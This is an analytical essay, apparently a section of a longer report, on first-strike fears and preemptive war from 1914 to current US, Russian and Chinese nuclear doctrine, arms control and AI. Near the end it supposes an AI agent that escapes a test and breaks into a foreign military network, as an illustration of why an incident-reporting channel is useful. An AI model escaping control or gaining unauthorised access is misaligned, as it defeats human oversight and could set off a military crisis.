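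He also found plenty of evidence that leaders in Berlin had preventive motives. Russia was planning to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent in four years. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", and recalled the generals saying that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time. This is a version of claim B, in which the leading side expects to lose its lead.

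### Did German planners expect to win easily?

Keir Lieber, Daryl Press's co-author, rejects much of this account. In *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, Lieber (2007) argued that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. In his view, they didn't misunderstand modern weapons, and they didn't attack because they feared their enemies would move first. An anonymous reader's notes on the article, *The New History of World War I and What it Means* (2021), list some of his evidence. German officers welcomed Russian mobilisation because it would let them present the war to the public as defensive. The officers who best understood how long the war might last were among the keenest to start it.

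The German army was less united than this implies. The historian Oliver Stein, in 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, found that Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff until the end of 1905, thought he could defeat France within weeks. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, came to expect a long war. Moltke removed the Netherlands from the invasion plan so that Germany could keep trading through a neutral neighbour, and tried to build up stockpiles. The War Ministry, which expected a short war, blocked him. Despite this disagreement, all of them wanted a powerful offensive.

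Lieber's evidence is strong against the idea that the General Staff blundered into war expecting an easy victory. It is weaker against Van Evera's claim about preemption, which depends mostly on Russian and French fears. Van Evera wrote that German leaders apparently didn't think anyone could mobilise secretly. Snyder and Lieber continued the argument in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008), and historians have not settled it. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF finds it unsurprising that the leaders of 1914 failed to understand one another, given that disinterested scholars still can't agree after a century.

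If Lieber is right, the case is more worrying for nuclear powers. The formal models suggest that two sides can both believe in a first-strike advantage and stay at peace, provided they expect even a successful war to be ruinous. Moltke expected something close to ruin and still wanted to fight, because he thought waiting would be worse. But he did not expect to lose Berlin in the first hour of the war, and a leader who expected such a loss might well judge differently.

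### Vulnerable bombers in the 1950s

For most of the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union relied on bombers, which an attacker could destroy on the ground. This was the first period in which two nuclear powers could both plausibly have believed claim A.

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, did more than anyone to make Americans worry about a disarming first strike. In the early 1950s he led a study that found a surprise attack could destroy many American bombers at their overseas bases. In his essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, he disputed the common assumption that owning nuclear weapons was enough to deter an attack. He argued that a retaliatory force had to be affordable to keep ready in peacetime. It then had to survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and do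 enough damage despite the enemy's shelters.

An invented example shows why he thought this so demanding. If a force of 1,000 bombers lost half its remaining strength at each of the five wartime stages, it would do only about 31 bombers' worth of damage. An attacker wouldn't need to destroy the whole force on the ground if its air defences could shoot down most of the bombers that took off.

Wohlstetter also doubted that the prospect of heavy losses would always deter Soviet leaders. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. He could imagine Soviet leaders expecting to lose fewer people than that if they struck first, and more if they waited. His argument depended on competent Soviet planning and on Soviet missiles arriving in large numbers. He said much less about whether Soviet leaders were inclined to take such a gamble.

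American officials meanwhile debated whether to strike before the Soviet Union caught up. In 1950 the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after a newspaper quoted him saying he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites in a week if ordered to. In a private memorandum in 1953, President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state whether their duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the best available moment. By early 1955 his administration had formally rejected preventive war.

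That still left preemption. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bombers, told a government adviser in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet aircraft on the ground if he saw them gathering for an attack. The adviser objected that this was not national policy, and LeMay replied that it was his policy. Soviet officers had similar ideas. Stalin's military doctrine had played down the importance of surprise, but in 1955, two years after his death, Marshal Pavel Rotmistrov wrote in the General Staff's journal that Soviet forces must be ready to forestall a surprise attack by striking first. He distinguished this from preventive war.

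Influential officers on both sides therefore held something close to claim A, but claim B was closer to the truth. By the late 1950s the United States had more than 1,500 bombers that could reach the Soviet Union from home or overseas bases. The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 that could reach the United States. An American surprise attack might have destroyed nearly all of these Soviet bombers, while a Soviet attack would probably have brought devastating retaliation.

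The Soviet leaders' restraint is therefore easy to explain, but American leaders passed up what may have been a real opportunity. Before U-2 spy planes began to fly over the Soviet Union in 1956, American planners had only a rough idea of where many targets were. Even a successful attack could have left Soviet forces able to destroy Western European cities. Eisenhower also worried about the aftermath. In 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a ruined region, without a government, that stretched from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

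The opportunity remained in 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, sent the president's military adviser a plan for a surprise attack on 46 Soviet bomber bases, 26 staging bases and up to eight missile sites. With two aiming points for each missile site, there were 88 targets, and about 55 bombers would have been enough. President Kennedy asked the military detailed questions about striking first but did not strike. The plan depended on the bombers arriving undetected, and it would have left most of the weapons aimed at Europe untouched.

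New forces were already reducing the vulnerability that worried Wohlstetter. By 1960 the United States kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, and its first submarine with Polaris missiles went on patrol that November. Minuteman missiles entered service in hardened silos in 1962. The Soviet Union deployed large numbers of silos and modern missile submarines later in the decade. An attacker that once needed to hit a few dozen airfields now had to destroy hundreds of silos and find submarines at sea. As the models predict, both governments made the belief false by building forces that could survive a first strike, but this took them more than ten years.

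### Israel strikes first in 1967

Israel's attack on Egypt's air force on 5 June 1967 is the clearest example of a first strike that worked. In May, Egypt had moved its army into Sinai, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel sent almost its whole air force against Egyptian airfields, keeping only 12 fighters at home. The pilots arrived after the Egyptian dawn patrols had landed, while many senior officers were on their way to work. Israel destroyed 286 of Egypt's 420 combat aircraft that day, according to Michael Oren's *Six Days of War* (2002).

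On 2 June Egypt's President Nasser told his commanders that Israel would probably attack within two or three days. According to Oren, the head of the air force objected to waiting for the attack, but Nasser thought that striking first would lose Egypt international support and might bring the United States into the war. The commanders reportedly expected an Israeli attack to destroy up to a fifth of their aircraft. Waiting would have been sensible if they had been right, but Egypt lost more than two-thirds.

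Each government therefore understood that striking first would matter, and Israel did so. It is less clear whether Israel was right to expect an Egyptian attack. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack. Israel also found it hard to wait because it had called up so many reservists that its economy was stalling. This pressure meant that less fear of an Egyptian attack was enough to justify striking first, just as less fear of a nuclear attack would be enough for a government that was losing a conventional war.

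By Oren's figures, 134 Egyptian aircraft survived. They made little difference that day, because Israel controlled the sky and could destroy the Egyptian army from the air. If even a few of those aircraft had carried nuclear bombs, the attack would have risked catastrophe.

Egypt later built concrete aircraft shelters and a dense belt of anti-aircraft missiles, so Israel could not have repeated its 1967 success without heavier losses. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. The army's chief of staff asked to launch an air strike on Syria first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, mainly because she feared that Israel would lose American help if it appeared to have started the war. Nasser in 1967 and Meir in 1973 both gave up the military advantage of striking first for political reasons, and both countries suffered badly as a result.

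### The war scare of 1983

In late 1983 the United States began deploying 108 Pershing II missiles in West Germany. They were a response to Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at Europe, but Moscow saw the Pershings as weapons for a decapitation strike because they were very accurate and could arrive within about ten minutes. The United States said they could not reach Moscow, but Soviet planners doubted this and in any case had command posts further west. Even if all 108 had worked perfectly, they could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's 1,400 or so silo-based missiles, let alone its submarines. Moscow feared that nobody would be left to give the order to retaliate, which is also why it built Perimeter.

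In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services began looking for signs of an American attack, in a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that Moscow told its officers to count lit windows at the Ministry of Defence and to watch for blood drives. Many of them didn't believe that an attack was coming, but they reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them, and their reports gave Moscow more reason to worry.

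The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength. A 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. The model fixed American strength at 100. Soviet officials thought their country was safe at 60 or above, but by 1984 its score had fallen to 45. According to the report, a score below 40 would have meant that Soviet leaders could no longer guarantee the country's security, and one source claimed that a Soviet preemptive attack would have followed within weeks.

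There are strong reasons to doubt that last claim. Nobody has produced a Soviet order linking a score to an attack, and a country that was falling behind would have had little hope of winning a nuclear war it started against a stronger one. But the model could have done harm by making a gradual economic decline look like an approaching military deadline.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The board reported that Soviet forces in East Germany and Poland raised their alert level, and that some aircraft in East Germany may have been loaded with nuclear bombs. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Germany, advised against raising the alert level of American forces in response. The board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on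 a hair trigger".

Other evidence suggests the danger was much smaller. In a May 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real risk of imminent war. The historian Mark Kramer found no sign that the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main committee, had discussed the Able Archer exercise. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles argued that Soviet-bloc intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy inside NATO, later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing an attack.

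The alert in East Germany, if it happened as the board described, suggests that some commanders took the possibility of an attack seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone in Moscow was close to ordering a strike. There is much better evidence that Soviet leaders had a lasting fear of decapitation than that war nearly broke out in November. Only the Soviet side had that fear. American leaders did not think they could disarm the Soviet Union, and several of them, including President Reagan, were surprised to learn that Soviet leaders might fear being disarmed.

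### American nuclear primacy in 2006

Lieber and Press revived the question in 2006, arguing in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (*Foreign Affairs*) that the United States might soon be able to disarm Russia or China with a first strike. Russia had 58 per cent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. Its submarines rarely went on patrol, and its mobile launchers spent most of their time in garrison. China had 18 intercontinental missiles in silos and kept their warheads in storage.

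Lieber and Press tested the claim for Russia with a computer model that used published figures for the accuracy, power and reliability of American weapons. They assigned the most accurate warheads to the hardest targets, and the fastest to the forces that could react soonest. They also aimed at least one submarine warhead or stealthy cruise missile at each Russian weapon system, because Russia's early-warning system had gaps. They found that a surprise attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than assumed, or only 70 per cent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder.

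Those checks covered how well the weapons worked. The result depended far more on surprise. With a week's notice, Russia could have sent its submarines to sea and its launchers into the forest. One Delta IV submarine, with 16 missiles carrying four warheads each, could have fired 64 warheads in reply. Lieber and Press openly assumed a peacetime attack, and they didn't recommend one. But a president would be most tempted to strike in a crisis, when surprise would be least likely.

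Yegor Gaidar, a former acting prime minister, reported in the *Financial Times* that the article had caused an uproar in Moscow. Peter Flory, a senior Pentagon official, replied in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States neither had nor wanted a first-strike capability. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, argued that no American president could count on Russia failing to respond. In China, the arms-control scholar Li Bin replied in an article called *Paper Tiger with Whitened Teeth* that he doubted Washington could gain much politically from its advantage.

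Nobody tried to use the advantage, if it existed. Russia went on to replace its old missiles and submarines, and China now has about 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Both countries had other reasons to modernise, so it would be wrong to credit the article with much of this. But a rival that accepted Lieber and Press's argument would have done roughly the same.

### How rare is preemptive war?

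In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined a standard list of roughly 70 wars between states since 1816. He called a war preemptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. Only three qualified. According to a Carnegie Council article, they were the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six Day War of 1967. In Korea, Chinese troops attacked American-led forces that were advancing towards China's border.

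Three wars in about 70 is roughly 4 per cent, and the true share may be lower. If Lieber is right about 1914, one of the three is doubtful, and Israel had reasons to attack in 1967 besides fear. The Carnegie Council article says such wars are rare because governments can seldom tell whether a rival's preparations are offensive or defensive. Reiter also emphasised the political damage of attacking first, which held back Nasser and Meir.

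Reiter's figure is reassuring about the past, but it measures the share of wars that began with preemption, not the chance that fear of being second will turn a crisis into war. Nobody can calculate that chance without a reliable count of the crises in which rivals both strongly believed claim A, and no such count exists. If there had been only ten of these crises since 1816, and three had led to preemptive war, the chance of war in such a crisis would be 30 per cent, even though preemptive wars would still make up only 4 per cent of all wars.

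No nuclear power has ever struck another's nuclear forces first. If there have been n serious crises between nuclear powers without such a strike, and each carried the same independent risk, the highest risk consistent with that record at the usual 95 per cent level is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If ten crises ended peacefully, the risk of nuclear war in each could still have been as high as 26 per cent. If 30 did, it could have been nearly 10 per cent. Either risk would be intolerable. The real risk may have been far lower, but there have been too few crises to prove it.

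Most of those crises also came after submarines and silos had made a disarming strike look hopeless, so they reveal little about how leaders would behave if AI made one look feasible. The closest precedent is the period from about 1950 to 1961. The United States may have been able to disarm the Soviet Union then, and it expected to lose that ability. Two presidents decided not to use it, though neither thought a Soviet attack was hours away.

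## How do the United States, Russia and China judge the danger now?

Nobody outside government can read what today's presidents write in private about striking first, the way historians can read Eisenhower's private writing, so the evidence has to come from official doctrine, strategists' writing and the weapons each state is buying.

Doctrine carries the most authority, but governments write it partly for their rivals to read. Strategists can be franker, but few have seen a war plan, and one worried analyst doesn't speak for a government. Weapons are the strongest evidence, because a government has to give up something else to pay for them. But they are better evidence of what a state could do than of why it wants to.

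| What a government believes | What it would probably build | What it would probably do in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim A: whoever strikes first wins | Weapons that can destroy silos and find submarines | Get ready to fire first |
| Claim B: only the AI leader can win by striking first, and the rival leads | More launchers, better warning, ways past missile defences | Disperse early, prepare to launch on warning |
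| Its own retaliation is secure | Replacements for old weapons, in similar numbers | Wait |

Real governments buy a mixture, and the same missile can belong in more than one row.

### The United States

American doctrine has long required counterforce. The Obama administration's 2013 guidance required the armed forces to keep "significant counterforce capabilities", and no later administration has publicly dropped the requirement. The United States has also never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

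The usual justification is damage limitation, the aim of losing fewer cities in a war, but this may be changing. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation and give the president more options for using smaller nuclear weapons in a regional war. According to Mediafax's *NBC News*, a Romanian summary of the same report, the new strategy would keep all existing options.

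Colby has also come close to saying that the United States can't disarm China, which Washington has traditionally refused to admit. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) quotes him telling a conference in August that, since both countries have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". He added that a plausible plan could not depend on solving the problem by taking out the enemy's forces.

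Colby probably wouldn't talk like this if he believed that an American first strike on China would win a war today. But he is one official, he wasn't discussing AI, and others in Washington disagree with him. A congressional staffer told NBC that the study was completely out of line with President Trump's wishes. Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans* reports that the review was still secret in late November, when two Democratic senators asked for a classified briefing on it.

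Congress has provided money to reopen missile tubes on the Ohio-class submarines and has told the Pentagon to plan for putting extra warheads on land-based missiles. The Navy closed four tubes on each of its 14 submarines to comply with New START. Reopening all of them would make room for 56 more missiles, or about 220 to 280 warheads at the usual load. Those warheads would be accurate enough to threaten Chinese silos, so Beijing would have reason to see them as first-strike weapons. They would be just as suitable for retaliation, because submarines are the American launchers hardest for an enemy to destroy.

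The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for smaller nuclear arsenals, argues that damage limitation makes nuclear war more likely. If Russia or China expects the United States to attack its missiles, that country has a reason to fire them sooner. Models of first-strike fear describe the same pressure. The argument is sound, but dropping the damage-limitation requirement might not help much, because the accurate warheads would still exist and Chinese planners could not check whether the United States had really changed its targets.

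Russia and China also object to American plans for "left of launch" attacks, which would stop missiles before they are fired. The heads of the US Army and Navy recommended the approach in a 2014 memorandum because interceptors were becoming unaffordable. In 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests. President Trump's 2025 order for the Golden Dome shield calls for ways to defeat missile attacks before launch, including attacks by "peer" rivals as well as small states. Public documents show that the United States wants some ability of this kind, but they don't show that it could use it against Russia or China.

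American policy is fairly clear that a human must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is permissive about nearly all other uses of AI in command systems. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress put a similar principle into the defence law for 2025. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions.

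Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people sometimes misdescribe this policy as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command and control. He calls such a ban "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be very useful for early warning. He also recalls that Pentagon officials thought it was strange to bother with a promise on nuclear decisions when he proposed one in 2021.

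### Russia

Russian leaders have complained for years about the threat of an American disarming strike. In December 2022 President Putin said that the United States had a concept of a preventive disarming strike and that Russia should perhaps think about adopting it. Yet in October 2023 he told the Valdai Club, a Russian discussion forum, that hundreds of Russian missiles would be in the air soon after Russia detected an attack, and that no enemy would survive.

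The two statements are consistent if Putin thinks Russia's safety depends on firing in time. Russia's 2024 deterrence policy supports this reading. Besides the condition about attacks that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, it allows Russia to use nuclear weapons before any nuclear explosion if it has reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way, or that a large force of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones has taken off and crossed the border. The policy also lists missile defences and weapons in space among the dangers that Russia's nuclear forces must deter.

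Russia's new delivery systems are the best evidence of what worries its planners. Putin presented several of them in 2018 as an answer to American missile defence and to the 2002 American withdrawal from the treaty that had limited it. The Avangard glider manoeuvres on its way to the target. The Poseidon torpedo travels underwater, where no interceptor could reach it. The Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could in principle approach from any direction. Russia's top general said it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in an October 2025 test.

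A weapon that takes 15 hours to arrive is poorly suited to a surprise attack on missile silos, but its slowness matters much less in retaliation. If these weapons work, which outsiders can't confirm, they are mainly useful for reaching American cities after an American first strike and despite American missile defenses. Russia began planning for that combination long before anyone thought AI might find submarines, so its fear doesn't depend on AI.

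The Oreshnik, a new Russian intermediate-range missile, is less suited to retaliation. Russia first fired it at Ukraine in November 2024 and has since placed some in Belarus, where they could hit command posts in Europe within minutes. Although Russia fears a strike on its own leadership, Putin has threatened to use the missile against "decision-making centres" in Kyiv.

Russian strategists are divided over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2023 the foreign-policy analyst Sergei Karaganov argued that Russia might have to strike targets in Europe with nuclear weapons to frighten the West into backing down. Alexey Arbatov and two colleagues replied in the newspaper Kommersant that nuclear war was a bad way to solve problems. Putin said that he saw no need to lower the nuclear threshold, but the following year he widened the conditions for nuclear use. Even Karaganov was proposing a limited strike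 to change minds in the West, not a strike to disarm the United States.

Luba Zatsepina, of Liverpool John Moores University, thinks Russia and the United States mean different things by deterrence. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) traces the Russian term "strategic deterrence" to Russia's 2010 military doctrine. In the West, deterrence usually means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. The Russian idea covers a continuous effort to influence an opponent, in peace and war, by military and other means. It allows for deliberate vagueness, using force to send a message, and escalating early.

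Suppose Westmark destroys one empty Norland airfield in the middle of a war, as a warning to stop. Westmark thinks it is still deterring Norland, but Norland thinks deterrence has failed and its other airfields are next, so it has a reason to strike before it loses them. Zatsepina argues that AI would probably make such misreadings worse, because each state would build its own assumptions into its software. She bases this on Russian doctrine, leaders' statements and earlier scholarship, and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. Putin's 2017 remark to students that whoever led in AI would rule the world sounds like claim B, but it is weak evidence about Russian war plans because he made it in a talk on science at the start of the school year.

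### China

China's official promise never to use nuclear weapons first is the opposite of claim A. American officials have long doubted that China would keep the promise in a desperate war, but the promise fits China's practice of storing most of its warheads away from its missiles.

China's early-warning system is harder to interpret. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Sciences, says that China could fire back after confirming a nuclear attack but before the warheads landed, and that this would respect its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. That is true only if the warning is correct, because after a false warning China would have started a nuclear war while believing that it was keeping its promise.

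Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar, argued in 2011 that China's missile submarines were noisy enough to be vulnerable to American anti-submarine forces. His *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in any of them. Wu thought China had relied on the attacker's doubt about whether it had found every missile. If he is right, better sensors would threaten China in a way they don't threaten Russia, because they would reduce that doubt.

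Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reported in *Tides of Change* (2018) that Chinese experts took American submarine-hunting seriously, including new sensor networks and underwater drones. Lora Saalman, who studies Chinese-language military writing, argued in *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) that Chinese experts worried more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one. They were therefore interested in AI for earlier warning. A state with that worry would set its software to raise the alarm on fairly weak evidence, which would catch more real attacks but also produce more false alarms.

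These writers know the subject well, but they are not China's leaders. Scholars in China must be careful about what they publish on nuclear forces, so their silence on a point may mean very little. None of their work shows that Xi Jinping thinks AI has made an American first strike feasible.

### Two explanations for China's build-up

The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). SIPRI estimates that China had 620 in January 2026, so it would need to add about 76 a year to reach 1,000. SIPRI's estimate rose by 100 during 2024 but by only 20 during 2025.

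Fear of a disarming strike explains much of this. In 2006 an attacker would have needed about 36 warheads to put two on each of China's 18 silo-based missiles. Today it would need 686 for 343 silos. China has loaded perhaps a third of its newest silos, but an attacker would have to hit them all unless it knew which ones were loaded. Adding three to five warheads for each of China's 132 mobile intercontinental launchers brings the total to about 1,080 to 1,350. That is 60 to 75 per cent of the warheads the United States has deployed, so such a strike would leave it with few to deter Russia.

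China's newer submarine missile, the JL-3, also fits this explanation. It can reach parts of the United States from waters close to China, so China's noisy submarines would no longer have to slip past American ones to get within range. The Soviet Union similarly built longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay near home.

But a government that only wanted to survive a first strike could have built more mobile launchers, which an attacker has to find. Silos make more sense if China plans to launch on warning or also wants a large force that everyone can see. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), Zhao argued that Chinese leaders expect a bigger arsenal to make the United States accept China's rise and treat it with more respect. On this reading, China did not set the size of its arsenal by calculating how many warheads would survive an attack. China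 certainly wanted others to see its nuclear missiles in September 2025, when it displayed land-, sea- and air-launched ones at a military parade.

A third possibility is that Beijing wants to discourage the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan. To do that, China would need to be confident that American nuclear threats wouldn't work, which again requires forces that can survive a first strike. The same silos can serve all of these overlapping aims.

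Fear of a first strike best explains China's early-warning satellites and the number of its silos. It explains the intermediate-range DF-26 missile less well, because that missile is more useful in a regional war. The build-up is poor evidence that China believes it could win by striking first. Even if China had 1,000 warheads, aiming two at each American silo would use 800 of them, and China would still have no way to find American submarines.

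### How Moscow and Beijing see Golden Dome

In May 2025 Russia and China issued a joint statement calling Golden Dome deeply destabilising. They objected that the plan ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons and would encourage left-of-launch attacks, which they described as preventive or preemptive. A year earlier they had complained that the United States was combining missile defence with precise conventional weapons and preparations for decapitation. Their argument is claim B without the AI. It holds that only the United States could gain by striking first, because only it would have defences to intercept the missiles that survived its strike.

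Trump's order probably worried them by calling for defences "postured to defeat a countervalue attack", meaning an attack on cities. That is how the victim of a disarming strike would probably retaliate with its surviving missiles. The order also gives a more innocent purpose, to guarantee America's own second-strike capability. Interceptors near missile fields could serve that purpose, but any near New York would mainly protect the city.

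Speaking separately, China and Russia have differed in tone. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of seeking absolute security for itself and asked it to abandon the shield. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, at first called the shield a sovereign matter for the United States and said it made talks on strategic stability necessary. Moscow was hoping for better relations with Trump at the time, which may explain its milder response.

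Russian and Chinese complaints about American missile defence are weak evidence of fear, because both countries were making them long before AI was an issue and both have missile defences of their own. Russia keeps 68 interceptors around Moscow. Russia's spending on ways to get past missile defences is much better evidence of fear than anything its diplomats have signed.

### Do the three governments share a belief?

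No public evidence shows that any of the three governments accepts claim A. China's doctrine and stored warheads fit it badly. Russia's most unusual new weapons would be nearly useless in a surprise attack. US forces come closest to fitting it, but the official in charge of the US nuclear review denies that anyone can dominate.

There is much better evidence that Russia and China fear an American advantage. Their officials have expressed this fear in joint written statements, Chinese scholars have tried to measure the advantage, and both countries have spent heavily on forces that make sense if they believe it exists. The advantage they describe comes mainly from missile defence, accurate weapons and attacks on missiles before launch. AI could strengthen each of these, but neither government has said publicly that AI alone would let the United States disarm it.

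All three powers also show some confidence that they could retaliate, most openly in Putin's boast about hundreds of missiles. Russia's confidence is uneasy if it depends on launching within minutes. American confidence rests more on submarines. China seems less confident than the other two, and seems to be spending to become more so.

This combination is safer than a shared belief in claim A, because no government thinks it would win by firing first. It is still dangerous in a crisis, because a state that fears the other's first strike may fire on a doubtful warning, even if the other never believed such a strike would work.

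### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Independent estimates of deployed warheads are higher, partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Each side could also inspect the other up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed.

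New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did too, and its officials complain that Washington never answered. The two governments still had no agreement when the six months ran out in August, and Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the United States had declined dialogue under present conditions.

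Each side blames the other. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026) that Washington wanted to be free to load its spare warheads. American funding for reopening submarine tubes partly supports his claim, but Russia could also load spare warheads. American officials say that a new treaty must include China, which refuses because its arsenal is about a sixth the size of America's. Russia wants any future talks to cover Britain and France. France announced in March that it would stop publishing the size of its arsenal, according to a Vietnamese report, Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026).

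The treaty did little about the dangers specific to AI. It didn't limit sensors, software, missile defence or most conventional weapons, and it wouldn't have stopped anyone from searching for submarines. It did limit the number of warheads an attacker could use to make up for poor information. With a 20-minute delay, attacking Russia's mobile launchers would take at least 2,400 warheads, far above the treaty's limit. The American stockpile holds 3,700, but many of those are bombs and cruise missiles that would arrive much too late.

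The end of the limits makes a large attack on Russia's launchers slightly less implausible in theory, but it doesn't help an attacker find submarines. The loss of inspections may matter more in practice, because satellites can count silos but not the warheads on each missile. Each side will have to estimate how many warheads the other has deployed, and military planners tend to overestimate.

### Human control over launch decisions

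On 16 November 2024, in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said this together. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that American officials had spent a couple of years trying to get China to make such a statement. He described the result as the same sentence in two accounts of a meeting, and would not call it an agreement. He also said it was simpler and narrower than the promise the United States made in 2022.

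If both governments mean the statement, neither will build a machine that starts a nuclear war by itself, which removes one route to accidental war. But a human can still order a first strike, so the statement does not affect claims A and B. It also allows AI to search for submarines, choose targets and judge warnings. Neither government can verify that the other is complying, and Russia, which inherited Perimeter, has not joined.

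The statement may weaken deterrence slightly by ruling out automatic retaliation, but a government can still let human officers retaliate if its leaders are dead.

Trump and Xi seem to have gone further in November 2026. After they met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both had agreed that AI should not act alone in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The agreement Bessent described would still allow a general to approve a computer's recommendation in five seconds. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He also said China's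 armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents.

### The American–Chinese talks on AI

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The official texts in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "superintelligence" where Beijing uses "AI". Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep decisions subject to human judgement. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

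The incident channel could ease first-strike fears in one fairly specific case. Suppose an AI agent made by a Norland company escapes from a test and breaks into a Westmark military network. Westmark might mistake the break-in for the start of a decapitation strike. A quick call from Norland, with technical details, could persuade Westmark to wait. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two countries would likely use the channel if an agent from one gained unauthorised access to computers in the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that an incident involving nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders.

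Triolo thinks each government needs a domestic rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents before the channel can work. The two governments then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a call. Westmark would also have to believe Norland's call, but Norland would have good reason to blame a runaway program if it really were about to strike. A call would therefore be most convincing if the two sides had often used the channel for minor accidents and found each other truthful.

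The dialogue doesn't restrict military AI. Nobody has proposed that either country reveal what its software can do against submarines, the secret that would matter most. McGuire told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September results might be close to the most the relationship can bear. He said the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief gives Beijing a reason to be patient, which lowers the risk if the main danger in claim B is a desperate attempt to stop the leader. It also makes serious limits harder to agree on, because neither country wants to stop while it thinks it can win.

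### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin held the first meeting of all three countries' leaders and signed a short declaration. According to the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

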